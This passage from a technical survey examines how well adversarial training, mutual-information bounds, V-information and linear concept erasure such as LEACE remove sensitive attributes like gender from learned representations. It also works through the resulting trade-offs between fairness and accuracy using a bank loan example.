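After the inversion, the discriminator is confidently wrong 90% of the time. Its loss jumps to 2.08 nats, although flipping its answers recovers the attribute as well as before. Replacing the bit with a coin toss would remove the leak but raise the loss by only half as much. An encoder that maximises this discriminator's loss will therefore invert the bit rather than randomise it. Once the discriminator adapts, its loss returns to 0.325 nats and the encoder can invert the bit again.

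Chen and colleagues also conclude in the PASS paper that lowering the adversary's estimate cannot guarantee less information. They call the information that the estimate misses "potentially unbounded", but the attributes they consider have finitely many values, so it can't exceed the attribute's entropy. By training new attackers on finished encoders, they and others have found that the estimate does miss information in practice.

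Gradient descent changes the encoder in steps much smaller than inverting a bit. H(Z | R) is the lowest loss any discriminator can reach, and near a minimum, small adjustments to the discriminator hardly change the loss. So if the discriminator is optimal and everything varies smoothly, a tiny change to the encoder changes the discriminator's loss and H(Z | R) by the same amount, to a first approximation, and the encoder moves in the right direction. It can go wrong if the discriminator is not optimal or the step is too big.

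Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) reach a similar diagnosis in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. They derive the adversarial loss from I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) and observe that it gives no upper bound on I(R;Z). They suspect that some of the error in practice comes from adversaries that don't reach the lowest possible loss, and they suggest "over-training" the adversary.

### Keeping the discriminator up to date

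The simplest way to follow that advice is to take several discriminator steps for each encoder step. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for removing gender or ethnicity from the vectors that a face-recognition system stores. The classifier takes three steps for each encoder step, at ten times the learning rate. This helps if the classifier's architecture can represent something close to the true posterior and three steps are enough to get there.

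Another option is to train the encoder against an ensemble of discriminators. Öztürk and colleagues describe a 2021 face-recognition method by Dhar and colleagues that does this, retraining the discriminators one at a time. While one adapts, the others still penalise the directions in which the attribute used to be visible. In the bit example, an ensemble might contain one discriminator for each orientation of the bit. If the encoder has to raise the loss of whichever discriminator is doing best, inverting the bit doesn't help, because the lowest loss stays at 0.325, while replacing the bit with a coin toss raises it to 1.204. But if the encoder only has to raise the average loss, removing the bit doesn't help either, because the average is 1.204 whether the bit is kept, inverted or replaced. The strongest discriminator's estimate is still a lower bound, so an ensemble can only protect against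 leaks that at least one member can find.

TEMPER also stores the vectors from the last 256 training batches. At each step, the classifier trains on the current batch and on one randomly chosen old one. This is meant to prevent the encoder from moving the attribute to a part of the vector that the classifier no longer uses. If the encoder moves the attribute from one coordinate to another and later back, a classifier that also trains on old batches is more likely to detect it.

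The memory is harmful when a bit is inverted. If the classifier's training data contain equal numbers of examples from before and after the inversion, the bit matches the attribute in exactly half of them. The best classifier for this mixture predicts a probability of one half whatever the bit's value, so the estimated leakage is zero even though the current representation still leaks 0.368 nats. Öztürk and colleagues acknowledge that the best classifier for a mixture of old and new vectors is generally not the best one for the new vectors. Removing the memory did not reduce recognition accuracy at equal leakage, but they kept the memory because they had fixed that setting before the main experiments.

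### Maximising the discriminator's entropy

In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti changed the encoder's objective. The discriminator still learns to minimise its log loss, but the encoder learns to maximise the entropy of the discriminator's output probabilities, which aims to make the discriminator uncertain instead of wrong.

In their example, an attribute has three values, and the first is correct. A discriminator that outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) has the same log loss as one that outputs a third for each value, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct value. But the first output has lower entropy, 1.01 nats compared with 1.10, because its probabilities are unequal. Maximising the log loss therefore doesn't favour either output over the other. A confident wrong answer has an even higher loss, and inverting the bit produces one.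 An encoder that maximises entropy instead gains nothing by inverting the bit, because the discriminator's probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1.

Computing the entropy also does not require the true attribute, so the encoder can learn even from examples whose attribute is unknown or should be withheld for privacy. The discriminator still needs labelled examples.

Proposition 2 of the TEMPER paper gives the condition under which this objective measures leakage. Let the k values of the attribute be equally common, and let the discriminator q output the true posterior. Then

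−E[H(q(· | R))] = I(R;Z) − log k,

so maximising the average entropy minimises the mutual information. Öztürk and colleagues make the values equally common by balancing every training batch. The identity itself would survive without balance, with H(Z) in place of log k, but the target would change. If 90% of applicants are men and R is independent of gender, the optimal discriminator answers "90% man" every time. A uniform answer would then be a sign of a bad discriminator. Roy and Boddeti state as a corollary that the best encoder makes the discriminator's output uniform whenever attribute and label are independent. For an optimal discriminator, this can only be true if the attribute's values are equally common.

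The condition also requires the discriminator to output the true posterior, which, as before, we cannot verify. Öztürk and colleagues point out that a constant classifier that gives every value the same probability has maximum entropy no matter how much R leaks. They also note that even if the classifier is optimal before a step, the gradient of its entropy generally differs from the gradient of H(Z | R). The ordinary log loss is better in that respect.

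The encoder can also raise the entropy without removing any information. Suppose it outputs the bit as a real number, +1 or −1, which the discriminator maps smoothly to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the encoder outputs +0.1 and −0.1 instead, the same discriminator gives probabilities of 0.555 and 0.445, and their entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.687 nats, almost the maximum of 0.693. The information is unchanged, because multiplying by ten restores the original values. TEMPER prevents this by rescaling each coordinate to a standard mean and spread before passing it to the classifier, but other reversible changes to the representation remain possible.

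Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, modify the entropy for attributes with many values, such as the identity of a face. They observe that predictor and adversary often learn at different speeds, and they worry about encoders that cause confusion only between people who look nothing alike. For each face, their objective therefore gives extra weight to confusion among the most similar people. This makes the adversary's task harder, but the target is no longer zero leakage, because a discriminator that concentrates its probability on a few look-alikes has learned roughly what the person looks like.

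### Upper bounds

If minimising a lower bound is unreliable, the logical alternative is to minimise an upper bound, because the mutual information cannot exceed the value that bound reaches. However, upper bounds require knowledge that lower bounds do not.

*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) presents an upper bound that is the counterpart of Barber and Agakov's lower bound. It exceeds the true mutual information by the divergence between q and the posterior, with the two distributions in the opposite order from the lower bound. But computing it requires the joint density of R and Z. For an attribute with only a few values, anyone who knew that density could calculate the true posterior and would not need a discriminator.

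Moyer and colleagues start from an identity that involves the input X:

I(R;Z) = I(R;X) − I(R;X | Z) + I(R;Z | X).

The last term is the information that R carries about the attribute beyond what the input already reveals. It is zero if the encoder computes R from X alone, with or without independent noise, and the bound depends on this assumption. The middle term equals H(X | Z) − H(X | R,Z). A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the input from R and Z, and its log loss can't be lower than H(X | R,Z). Therefore

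I(R;Z) ≤ I(R;X) − H(X | Z) + loss(decoder).

A poor decoder makes this bound too high, which is the safer error because it overstates leakage. Because the decoder receives Z as an input, the encoder can drop information about Z without making reconstruction harder.

In the bit example, let the input be the attribute itself, so that I(R;X) is 0.368 and H(X | Z) is zero. A decoder that copies Z has no loss, and the bound is exact. A bad decoder might ignore Z and assign probability 0.9 to the value of R. Its loss is 0.325, and the bound is 0.693, nearly twice the true value. If the encoder then inverts the bit, this decoder's loss rises to 2.083 and the bound to 2.451. Minimising this bound therefore penalises the inversion, which adversarial training rewards.

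The other two terms are the difficult ones. H(X | Z) is a property of the data, so it can be left out of training, but for images or loan applications nobody knows its value. An engineer can therefore lower the bound without knowing how far above zero it is. I(R;X) depends on the overall distribution of R, which is also hard to compute. Moyer and colleagues replace it with the average divergence between the encoder's outputs for pairs of inputs. With Gaussian noise in the encoder, each of these divergences has a simple formula. Without noise, they would be infinite for any two inputs with different representations.

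Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, compare matched and shuffled pairs. In a matched pair, R and Z come from the same case. In a shuffled pair, they come from cases drawn independently. With the true posterior, their bound is

I(R;Z) ≤ E_matched[log P(Z | R)] − E_shuffled[log P(Z | R)].

The bound holds because subtracting the mutual information from the right-hand side leaves, for each attribute value z, the logarithm of the average of P(z | R) minus the average of log P(z | R). This difference is never negative, because the logarithm is concave, and it is zero for every z only if R and Z are independent. In the bit example, the bound is −0.325 + 1.204 = 0.879 nats. This is a valid upper bound, but it is more than twice the true value and exceeds the attribute's entropy.

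The assumption is that one knows P(Z | R). (The bound works equally well with P(R | Z).) In adversarial training one knows neither, so Cheng and colleagues substitute a trained network q, and they say openly that the result may no longer be an upper bound. Let Q(R,Z) = P(R)q(Z | R) be the joint distribution that the network implies. The learned version then differs from the true mutual information by

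D(P(R)P(Z) ‖ Q) − D(P(R,Z) ‖ Q).

The estimate is an upper bound if this difference is at least zero, that is, if Q is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the product of the marginals. Cheng and colleagues prove that if this condition fails, the error is still no larger than the network's gap. They expect the gap to be small for a large, well-trained network. But an engineer cannot observe this gap, which also makes an ordinary discriminator's estimate too low.

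When the encoder inverts the bit and the old discriminator is kept as q, the two divergences are 0.511 and 1.758, and the supposed upper bound drops from 0.879 to −0.879. The learned bound also fails if the network ignores its input, because matched and shuffled pairs then get the same average score and the bound is zero for any representation.

For the private attributes in PASS, Chen and colleagues obtain an upper bound without a discriminator, by restricting what the system can release. Every output X′ comes from a fixed list of N real examples, and the system itself sets the probability of each replacement. Since the entropy of X′ is at most log N,

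I(X′;Z) ≤ log N − H(X′ | Z).

Estimates of the conditional entropy from small batches are too low on average, which makes the bound too high, so this error is also on the safe side. The bound reaches zero only if every item on the list is equally likely for each value of the attribute.

Adding noise to the encoder allows another computable bound. Moyer and colleagues mention one by Song and colleagues, I(R;Z) ≤ E[D(P(R | X,Z) ‖ m(R))], where the engineer chooses the distribution m. If the engineer also chose the noise, every term is known. But the bound limits all the information in R, whether or not it concerns the attribute. If a bank used it to certify a leak of at most 0.1 nats, its representation would hold at most 0.1 nats about anything in the application, less than the 0.673 nats in its decision to approve 60% of applicants and refuse 40%.

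A bound of this kind also applies only to the noisy version of the representation. Öztürk and colleagues prove that if the encoder adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each coordinate, the noisy vector carries at most ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) nats per coordinate about the attribute, where v is the coordinate's variance before the noise. This limit is 0.347 nats when v = σ², and it falls to 0.005 if the encoder then shrinks its output to a tenth. But TEMPER stores the vector without the noise and rescales it to a standard length, so the stored vector is the same as before the shrinking. In a variant of TEMPER that applied the privacy loss to the noisy vector, the training classifier fell to about chance, while a new attacker could still predict gender from the stored vector.

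## What a discriminator of limited power can certify

A discriminator's architecture, for instance a two-layer neural network of a certain width, limits the functions it can learn, because training adjusts only the weights. If the Bayes-optimal discriminator is not among those functions, even perfect training leaves the log loss above H(Z | R), and part of the leak goes undetected.

### Information that a given class can use

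Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined the quantity that such a discriminator measures at best. Let V be the class of functions available to it. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest log loss that any function in the class can reach:

H_V(Z | R) = min E[−log f(Z | R)], over all f in V.

H_V(Z) is the lowest loss without access to R. The V-information from R to Z is the difference,

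I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R).

The definition requires that the functions in V can ignore their input. V-information is therefore never negative, and it is zero if R and Z are independent, but zero V-information does not imply independence. The notation uses an arrow because the quantity is not symmetric. Predicting Z from R may be easy for functions in V while predicting R from Z is hard.

If V contains every possible function, the best one outputs the true posterior and V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. A smaller class can only have a higher minimum loss. For an attribute with finitely many values and a class that can output any constant probabilities, H_V(Z) is simply H(Z), so V-information is at most the mutual information. The shortfall of a real discriminator q then has two parts:

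I(R;Z) − [H(Z) − loss(q)] = [I(R;Z) − I_V(R→Z)] + [loss(q) − H_V(Z | R)].

The first bracket on the right is the information that no function in the class can use. The second is the loss that better training could still remove. Extra discriminator steps and higher learning rates affect only the second.

Restricting the class also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N examples is within

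4C + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true V-information with probability at least 1 − 2δ. B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities that functions in V assign, and C measures how well the class can fit random noise. C typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bound can be loose. If the discriminator never assigns a probability below 5%, B is about 3, and with 10,000 examples the second term alone comes to 0.16 nats at 95% confidence. The bound also assumes that the engineer has found the best function in V for the sample, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

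### Computation can make information usable

The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with RSA, a public-key encryption scheme. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text and the public key, so both versions carry the same mutual information about the messages' topic. But a language-processing model can hardly predict the topic from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore raises the V-information for such models from nearly zero to a substantial amount.

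The bank therefore loses the protection that a limit on mutual information would give against everyone who later builds on R. A limit on V-information restricts only predictors in V that receive R directly, so someone who transforms R first may obtain a vector from which a function in V can predict gender.

### Training against one class and attacking with another

Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial fairness methods, including that of Edwards and Storkey, minimise V-information for the discriminator's class. The entropy of the attribute is fixed, so lowering I_V(R→Z) means raising H_V(Z | R), the lowest loss that the discriminator's class can reach. Adversarial training does this if the discriminator stays at its optimum within the class, but the objective does not involve functions outside the class.

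They tested the consequence on three datasets. The attribute was gender in Adult (census records), age in German (credit records), and one of 18 combinations of age and gender in Heritage (health records). They used three classes, both as the discriminator's class during training and as the attacker's class afterwards:

| Class | How it predicts the attribute |
|---|---|
| V_A | A vote among the training examples, weighted by their distance from R |
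| V_B | A two-layer neural network |
| V_C | A three-layer neural network |

In one case, an attacker from V_B reached an AUC of 0.857 on a representation trained against V_A, even though training had spread the groups more evenly, as intended. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, and 0.5 is chance. Across all the pairings, an attacker usually extracted the least from the representation trained against its own class.

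The single AUC is stronger evidence than the overall pattern. Training against a class minimises what that class can extract, so any successful training should produce the pattern, even if all the leaks are small. An AUC of 0.857 shows that a large leak remained, but not whether V_A was unable to detect it or training had stopped too early.

Protection against one class of discriminators extends to any smaller class it contains. A wide enough three-layer network can reproduce any two-layer network, so driving V-information to zero for such three-layer networks also drives it to zero for two-layer ones. The distance-weighted vote and the networks do not contain each other.

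### Linear classifiers

The problem has an exact solution for linear classifiers. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of R, adds a constant, and turns the resulting score into a probability. R linearly guards Z if no such classifier has a lower loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds if and only if the mean of R is the same in every group. The result covers every loss that is convex in the score (its curve never bends downwards), including log loss.

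Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, replacing each person's score with their group's average score can't raise the average loss. The classifier is linear, so a group's average score is the score of its mean vector. If the means are equal, this replacement gives everyone the same score, so for every linear classifier some constant guess does at least as well.

Equal means are also necessary. If a discriminator starts from the best constant guess and gives a small weight to one coordinate of R, its log loss changes approximately in proportion to the covariance between that coordinate and the attribute. With two groups, this covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of the first group and m₁ and m₀ are the coordinate's means in the first and second groups. If the means differ, a small weight with the right sign lowers the loss.

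LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that makes the means equal while changing R as little as possible. It replaces R with

R′ = R − W⁺PW(R − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean of R. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which removes the correlations between coordinates and gives every direction the same variance. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened vector covaries with the attribute. For two groups, this is the single direction that separates their means. W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula thus subtracts the part of R that is linearly related to the attribute. Among all edits that do this with a linear map and a shift, this one has the smallest average squared change.

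Belrose and colleagues use a vector of two coordinates to show how LEACE can hide an attribute with a smaller change than deletion. The first coordinate, X₁, is +1 or −1 at random. The attribute Z is also +1 or −1, independently of X₁, and the second coordinate is X₁ + Z. Deleting the second coordinate would hide Z with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with X₁, which is already known from the first coordinate, and the average squared change is 1.

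Adversarial training has to search repeatedly for a strong attacker because it has no formula for what the best attacker can do. For linear attackers, the theorem provides one. An engineer computes the means and covariances once and inserts them into the formula, without training a discriminator that could fall behind the encoder. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with RLACE, which trains adversarially against linear classifiers, on removing gender from the language model BERT's vectors for short biographies. LEACE was about a hundred times faster and reduced linear gender classifiers to chance with a small edit, while RLACE brought them close to chance. The accuracy of a linear classifier for the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

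The means are estimated from a sample, so they may still differ slightly in new data. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a fully trained linear classifier performs at chance by construction on the data used for the edit, so that result is no evidence about anyone else's data. They also show that when the means are equal across the whole population, the attribute can still be linearly predictable among people with the same label.

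### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose the bank's representation has two coordinates, x and y. For men, each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For women, the mean is also 0 but the standard deviation is 3, so their vectors are more widely scattered around the origin. The group means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing and R linearly guards gender.

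By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that an applicant is a man is

ln 9 − (4/9)(x² + y²).

This is a quadratic function of the coordinates, so a discriminator that also receives x² and y² as inputs can output the true posterior. The probability of "man" is 90% at the origin and close to zero at a distance of 5. The best guess is "man" inside a circle of radius 2.22 and "woman" outside it, which is right for 92% of men and 76% of women.

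| Classifier | Lowest log loss (nats) | V-information (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| Linear, trained on log loss | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| Quadratic, trained on log loss | 0.367 | 0.326 | 84% |

The quadratic classifier's V-information equals the mutual information, because its class contains the true posterior. The leak is 0.326 nats out of a possible 0.693. A linear discriminator would detect none of it, no matter how long the engineer trained it or how many applicants the bank supplied.

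Even a linear classifier can do better than chance here if it is chosen for accuracy. The rule "woman if x is above 1.57, otherwise man" is right 62% of the time, because 30% of women but only 6% of men are above that threshold. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A linear classifier trained on log loss does not learn this rule because its score rises with x on both sides of the threshold, and the gain among women with large positive values is offset by the loss among those with large negative values.

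*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomials. Quadratic classifiers do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have equal means and equal covariance matrices. In the example, doubling the men's vectors and shrinking the women's by a third would give both groups a standard deviation of 2. Since both distributions are normal, they would then be identical, and the vectors would contain no information about gender.

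That edit treats men and women differently, so the bank would need to know each applicant's gender to apply it. It can also add new information to R, which the data-processing inequality does not rule out because the edit uses the attribute as well as R. Quirke and Belrose saw this happen when they tried to hide object categories in small photographs. They transformed each category differently, which turned the box of possible pixel values into a different slanted shape for each one. Two modern image classifiers learned slowly at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss fell sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. An attacker who stopped training before that drop would have judged the erasure a success.

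### Who will use the representation

Linear guardedness may be enough for a bank that does not share R and fits only linear models to it. Belrose and colleagues show that, under linear guardedness, every linear score has the same average in each group. If the bank set interest rates as a linear function of R, for instance, men and women would pay the same rate on average.

Approving or refusing a loan is less safe, because the decision applies a cut-off to the score. In the example above, a bank that approved everyone with x above 1.57 would approve 30% of women and 6% of men. The decision would carry 0.054 nats of information about gender. A linear classifier could use all of it, although it could use none of the information in R itself.

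A guarantee about accuracy does limit such gaps. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) considers two equally large groups and a representation from which no linear classifier can predict group membership with accuracy ε or more above that of a constant guess. Its result implies that the two groups' approval rates under any linear approve-or-refuse rule differ by less than 2ε. In the example, the best straight line beats chance by 12 percentage points, and the approval gap is twice that, 24 points.

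With more than two possible decisions, linear scoring can fully recover gender even when R linearly guards it. Ravfogel and colleagues consider four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of the plane. If the men's clusters lie around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the women's lie around (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four are equally common, then both groups have their mean at the origin, so R linearly guards gender. The bank could offer four loan products, compute a linear score for each, and assign each applicant the product with the highest score. Because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, suitable weights can give each quadrant its own product, which then reveals the applicant's gender.

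Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on biographies from which they had removed gender with RLACE. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most 2% better than guessing the majority gender. But in a worst-case test, the researchers trained a linear classifier to sort the biographies into four to eight categories chosen to reveal gender, and a second linear classifier recovered gender perfectly from the category alone. In their tests with two categories, classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

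If the bank publishes R, it no longer controls which classifiers people use, and a guarantee for one class of classifiers does not cover others. Moving to a richer class does not necessarily solve this. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes an eraser designed to defeat linear classifiers that use a fixed set of nonlinear features. It protected gender reasonably well against attackers using the same features, but attackers using different ones still recovered it. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, repeatedly retrain their nonlinear classifier during erasure because a new one can expose information that remains after earlier edits. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead minimise a measure of dependence that is zero only under full independence.

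Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect an attribute against all nonlinear attackers without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, R could contain the attribute in encrypted form. An eraser that can't decrypt it couldn't identify what to remove. An attacker without the key couldn't read it either, so requiring zero mutual information would be stricter than necessary while the key stayed secret.

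## What independence from an attribute guarantees and what it costs

Even if a bank knows that its model's output is exactly independent of gender, what this guarantees depends on which output is meant and among which applicants the independence holds. Fairness researchers have proposed several such constraints, and some of them conflict.

### Fairness criteria as information constraints

Demographic parity, or parity for short, requires the bank to approve men and women at the same rate. The decision is then independent of gender, so I(Z;Ŷ) = 0. Equalized odds instead compares people with the same label. Men and women who would repay must be approved at the same rate, and so must men and women who would default. The conditional mutual information I(Z;Ŷ | Y) is then zero, so once the label is known, the decision provides no further information about gender.

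A perfectly accurate bank satisfies equalized odds, because it approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. In the loan example it violates parity, since 80% of the men but 40% of the women would repay. To reach parity, it could approve three of the five men, all of whom would repay, and three of the five women, one of whom would not. But then 75% of the men who would repay get a loan, compared with 100% of the women who would, so the bank violates equalized odds.

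Zhang and colleagues enforce parity with a discriminator that receives only Ŷ, and equalized odds with one that also receives Y. The chain rule for mutual information explains why the extra input has this effect:

I(Z;Ŷ,Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ | Y).

The left side measures all the information that the better-informed discriminator can use. I(Z;Y) depends only on the data (0.086 nats in the loan example), so training can lower only the conditional term. The optimal discriminator's loss therefore cannot rise above H(Z | Y), which is 0.607 nats. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model satisfies equalized odds if it brings an optimal discriminator to this loss. An engineer who expected the loss to reach 0.693 nats would wrongly conclude that training had failed.

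Applying the chain rule in the other order gives

I(Z;Y) + I(Z;Ŷ | Y) = I(Z;Ŷ) + I(Z;Y | Ŷ).

The last term, I(Z;Y | Ŷ), is zero if approved men and approved women repay at the same rate, and refused men and refused women would also repay at the same rate as each other. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) calls this criterion sufficiency. Calibration is a special case. Under parity I(Z;Ŷ) is zero, so I(Z;Y | Ŷ) must be at least 0.086 nats. In the example with three approvals per group, every approved man repays but only two in three approved women do. No training method can avoid such a difference under parity as long as the groups repay at different rates.

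### Constraining the representation or the prediction

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a data owner who sells representations to other companies. Some buyers care only about accuracy, while others might discriminate on purpose. The owner cannot supervise the buyers' models, so the constraint has to apply to R. If I(R;Z) = 0, the data-processing inequality guarantees parity for every decision that uses R alone, including a malicious one. If I(R;Z | Y) = 0, every prediction of Y from R alone satisfies equalized odds. This guarantee does not cover predictions of other labels, because equalized odds depends on the label.

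A constraint on Ŷ covers only that one decision. Two decisions that each satisfy parity can together reveal gender. Suppose a bank decides on credit cards by tossing a coin, and its loan decision is always the same as the card decision for men and always the opposite for women. Each decision has a 50% approval rate in both groups, but anyone who sees both can work out the applicant's gender. If the bank makes only one decision and then discards R, the stronger constraint on R has no benefit.

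Checking a list of possible decisions for parity cannot replace requiring the representation R to be independent of the attribute. Suppose a fairness criterion requires some function of the data to have the same average in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the two groups' data follow different distributions, then for any finite list of such criteria that the groups pass, there is another that they fail.

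Madras and colleagues also derive a guarantee for imperfect independence. Their adversary maximises its accuracy in predicting the attribute, with both groups counting equally. If the best possible adversary has accuracy a, then the two groups' approval rates under any later rule based on R differ by at most 2a − 1. The proof treats the rule itself as an adversary that guesses "man" for everyone it approves and "woman" for everyone it refuses (or the reverse). If the approval rates differ by 40 points, as in the loan example, this guess is 70% accurate, so the best adversary must be at least 70% accurate. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the best possible adversary, which a trained adversary may not reach.

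### How large a gap a small leak allows

A limit on mutual information also limits the approval gap. Let d be the largest gap that any rule based on R could produce between two equally large groups. This is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of R, and each distribution lies at a distance of d/2 from their even mixture. According to Pinsker's inequality, the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats is at least twice the squared distance, so each group's divergence from the mixture is at least d²/2. The mutual information is the average of these two divergences. Hence I(R;Z) ≥ d²/2, or

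d ≤ √(2I).

In the loan example, where the decision carries 0.086 nats, the bound is 0.416 and the actual gap is 0.4.

Because the bound on the gap grows with the square root of the leak, a small leak can allow a noticeable gap. A leak of 0.01 nats is about 1.4% of the entropy of gender, yet it allows a gap of 14 percentage points. The bound is nearly tight here, since a bank that approved 57% of men and 43% of women would leak only 0.0098 nats.

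*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, by Umang Gupta and colleagues, proves a sharper result that also covers groups of unequal size. It replaces Pinsker's inequality with a stronger one, in which the divergence is at least

f(V) = max{ log((2+V)/(2−V)) − 2V/(2+V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }.

V is the sum of absolute differences between two distributions, which is twice their total variation distance. If one group makes up a share p of the population, the theorem states that a gap of Δ requires

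I(R;Z) ≥ (1−p)·f(pΔ) + p·f((1−p)Δ).

The printed result is weaker than it could be because its proof bounds the gap by V, when the gap can be at most V/2. For the loan example, it gives a limit of 0.83, about twice the simple bound of 0.416. Including the missing factor of 2 inside each f lowers the limit to 0.413, slightly below the simple bound.

The corrected formula also shows how group size matters. Keeping only the V²/2 term gives Δ ≤ √(I/(2p(1−p))), which equals √(2I) for equal groups and grows as one group gets smaller:

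| Leakage (nats) | Largest gap, equal groups | Largest gap, one group is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 points | 75 points |
| 0.01 | 14 points | 24 points |
| 0.001 | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 0.00005 | 1 point | 1.7 points |

The last row is hard to reach in practice, however strong the discriminator is. When a leak is this small, the standard error of the estimate is about √(2I/N) for N new applicants. The bank would need about 40,000 new applicants just to bring the standard error down to 0.00005 nats.

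### The price in accuracy

If two groups have different base rates (shares of people with a positive label), a classifier that satisfies parity must make errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference in base rates.

The proof uses the fact that a group's error rate is at least the difference between its approval rate and its base rate. For example, if 80% of men would repay and the bank approves 60% of men, it must be wrong about at least 20% of men. Under parity both groups have the same approval rate a, so their error rates are at least |0.8 − a| and |0.4 − a|, which add up to at least 0.4 for any a. The fair classifier in Roh and colleagues' example meets this limit exactly. Its accuracy is 80%, so its overall error is 20%, and because the groups are equally large, the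 two error rates add up to 0.4.

The sum counts both groups equally, but the overall error rate weights them by size, so it can be low even when the error rate for a minority is high. If women were 10% of applicants, the bank could approve 80% of both groups and make no mistakes about men. It would be wrong about 40% of women, but its overall error rate would be 4%.

A bank that accepts some inequality can make fewer errors. Zhao and Gordon show that the error rates then add up to at least the base-rate difference minus the approval gap. Combined with the square-root bound, this gives

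error(men) + error(women) ≥ 0.4 − √(2·I(R;Z)).

If the bank keeps the leakage below 0.01 nats, the sum is at least 0.26, so the average error is at least 13%. These are lower bounds, and the actual errors can be much higher. In Zhao and Gordon's test on census incomes, the lower bound on the sum was 0.17 at the strongest setting of adversarial training, but the measured sum was 0.36.

The proof does not depend on what Z stands for, so it also applies to domain adaptation, where Z is the dataset an example came from. Suppose that 80% of the labelled images but only 40% of the target images show a cat. If R is independent of the dataset, the error rates of any cat detector built on R must add up to at least 0.4 across the two datasets.

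Requiring parity and equalized odds together is far more restrictive. Under equalized odds, the bank approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who would not, with the same t and f for men and women. The approval rates are then 0.8t + 0.2f for men and 0.4t + 0.6f for women, and they differ by 0.4(t − f). Parity requires this difference to be zero, so t must equal f, and the decision is independent of repayment. Matsui Smola and Smola prove this for representations in general and give an approximate version. For the bank, t − f can be at most the sum of the approval gap and the larger equalized-odds gap, divided by 0.4. If the bank limits each gap to 4 percentage points, its approval rate for people who would repay can be at most 20 percentage points higher than its rate for people who would default.

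Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that their result "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". That conclusion depends on wanting both parity and equalized odds. In the loan example, a bank that wants only parity can be right 80% of the time, and one that wants only equalized odds can be right every time.

### When the task itself reveals the attribute

The data-processing inequality also gives a minimum for the leakage. If someone can compute the label Y exactly from R, then I(R;Z) ≥ I(Y;Z), which is 0.086 nats for the bank.

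The minimum leakage is highest when the task is to recognise people. A face-recognition system stores a vector R that identifies a person, and identity determines attributes such as recorded gender, Z. R therefore contains all the information about gender, so I(R;Z) = H(Z). This remains nearly true if recognition sometimes fails. With two equally common genders and an identification error of 1%, the gender inferred from identity is wrong at most 1% of the time, and Fano's inequality then implies a leak of at least 0.92 bits out of 1.

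No encoder can therefore reach zero leakage on a population it can identify, so methods such as TEMPER, which aim to hide gender in face-recognition vectors, must have a weaker goal. They might, for example, prevent a classifier from predicting the gender of people whose identity the attacker cannot look up. Mutual information does not measure success at that goal, which depends on what a particular attacker can learn and use.

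### Independence among people with the same label

Parity and equalized odds have counterparts in privacy. A hospital might share the vectors that a neural network computes from X-rays so that others can train diagnostic models, but want to hide another attribute of the patients. He et al. distinguish two ways a recipient could infer that attribute. The diagnosis may suggest it, which they call imputation, or the vector may reveal more about it than the diagnosis does, which they call conditional leakage. These correspond respectively to the two terms of the chain rule, I(Z;Y) and I(R;Z | Y).

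Independence between R and Z does not prevent conditional leakage. Let Y and Z be independent fair coin flips, and let R be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. R alone gives no information about Z, so I(R;Z) = 0. But anyone who also knows Y can work out Z with certainty, so I(R;Z | Y) is one bit.

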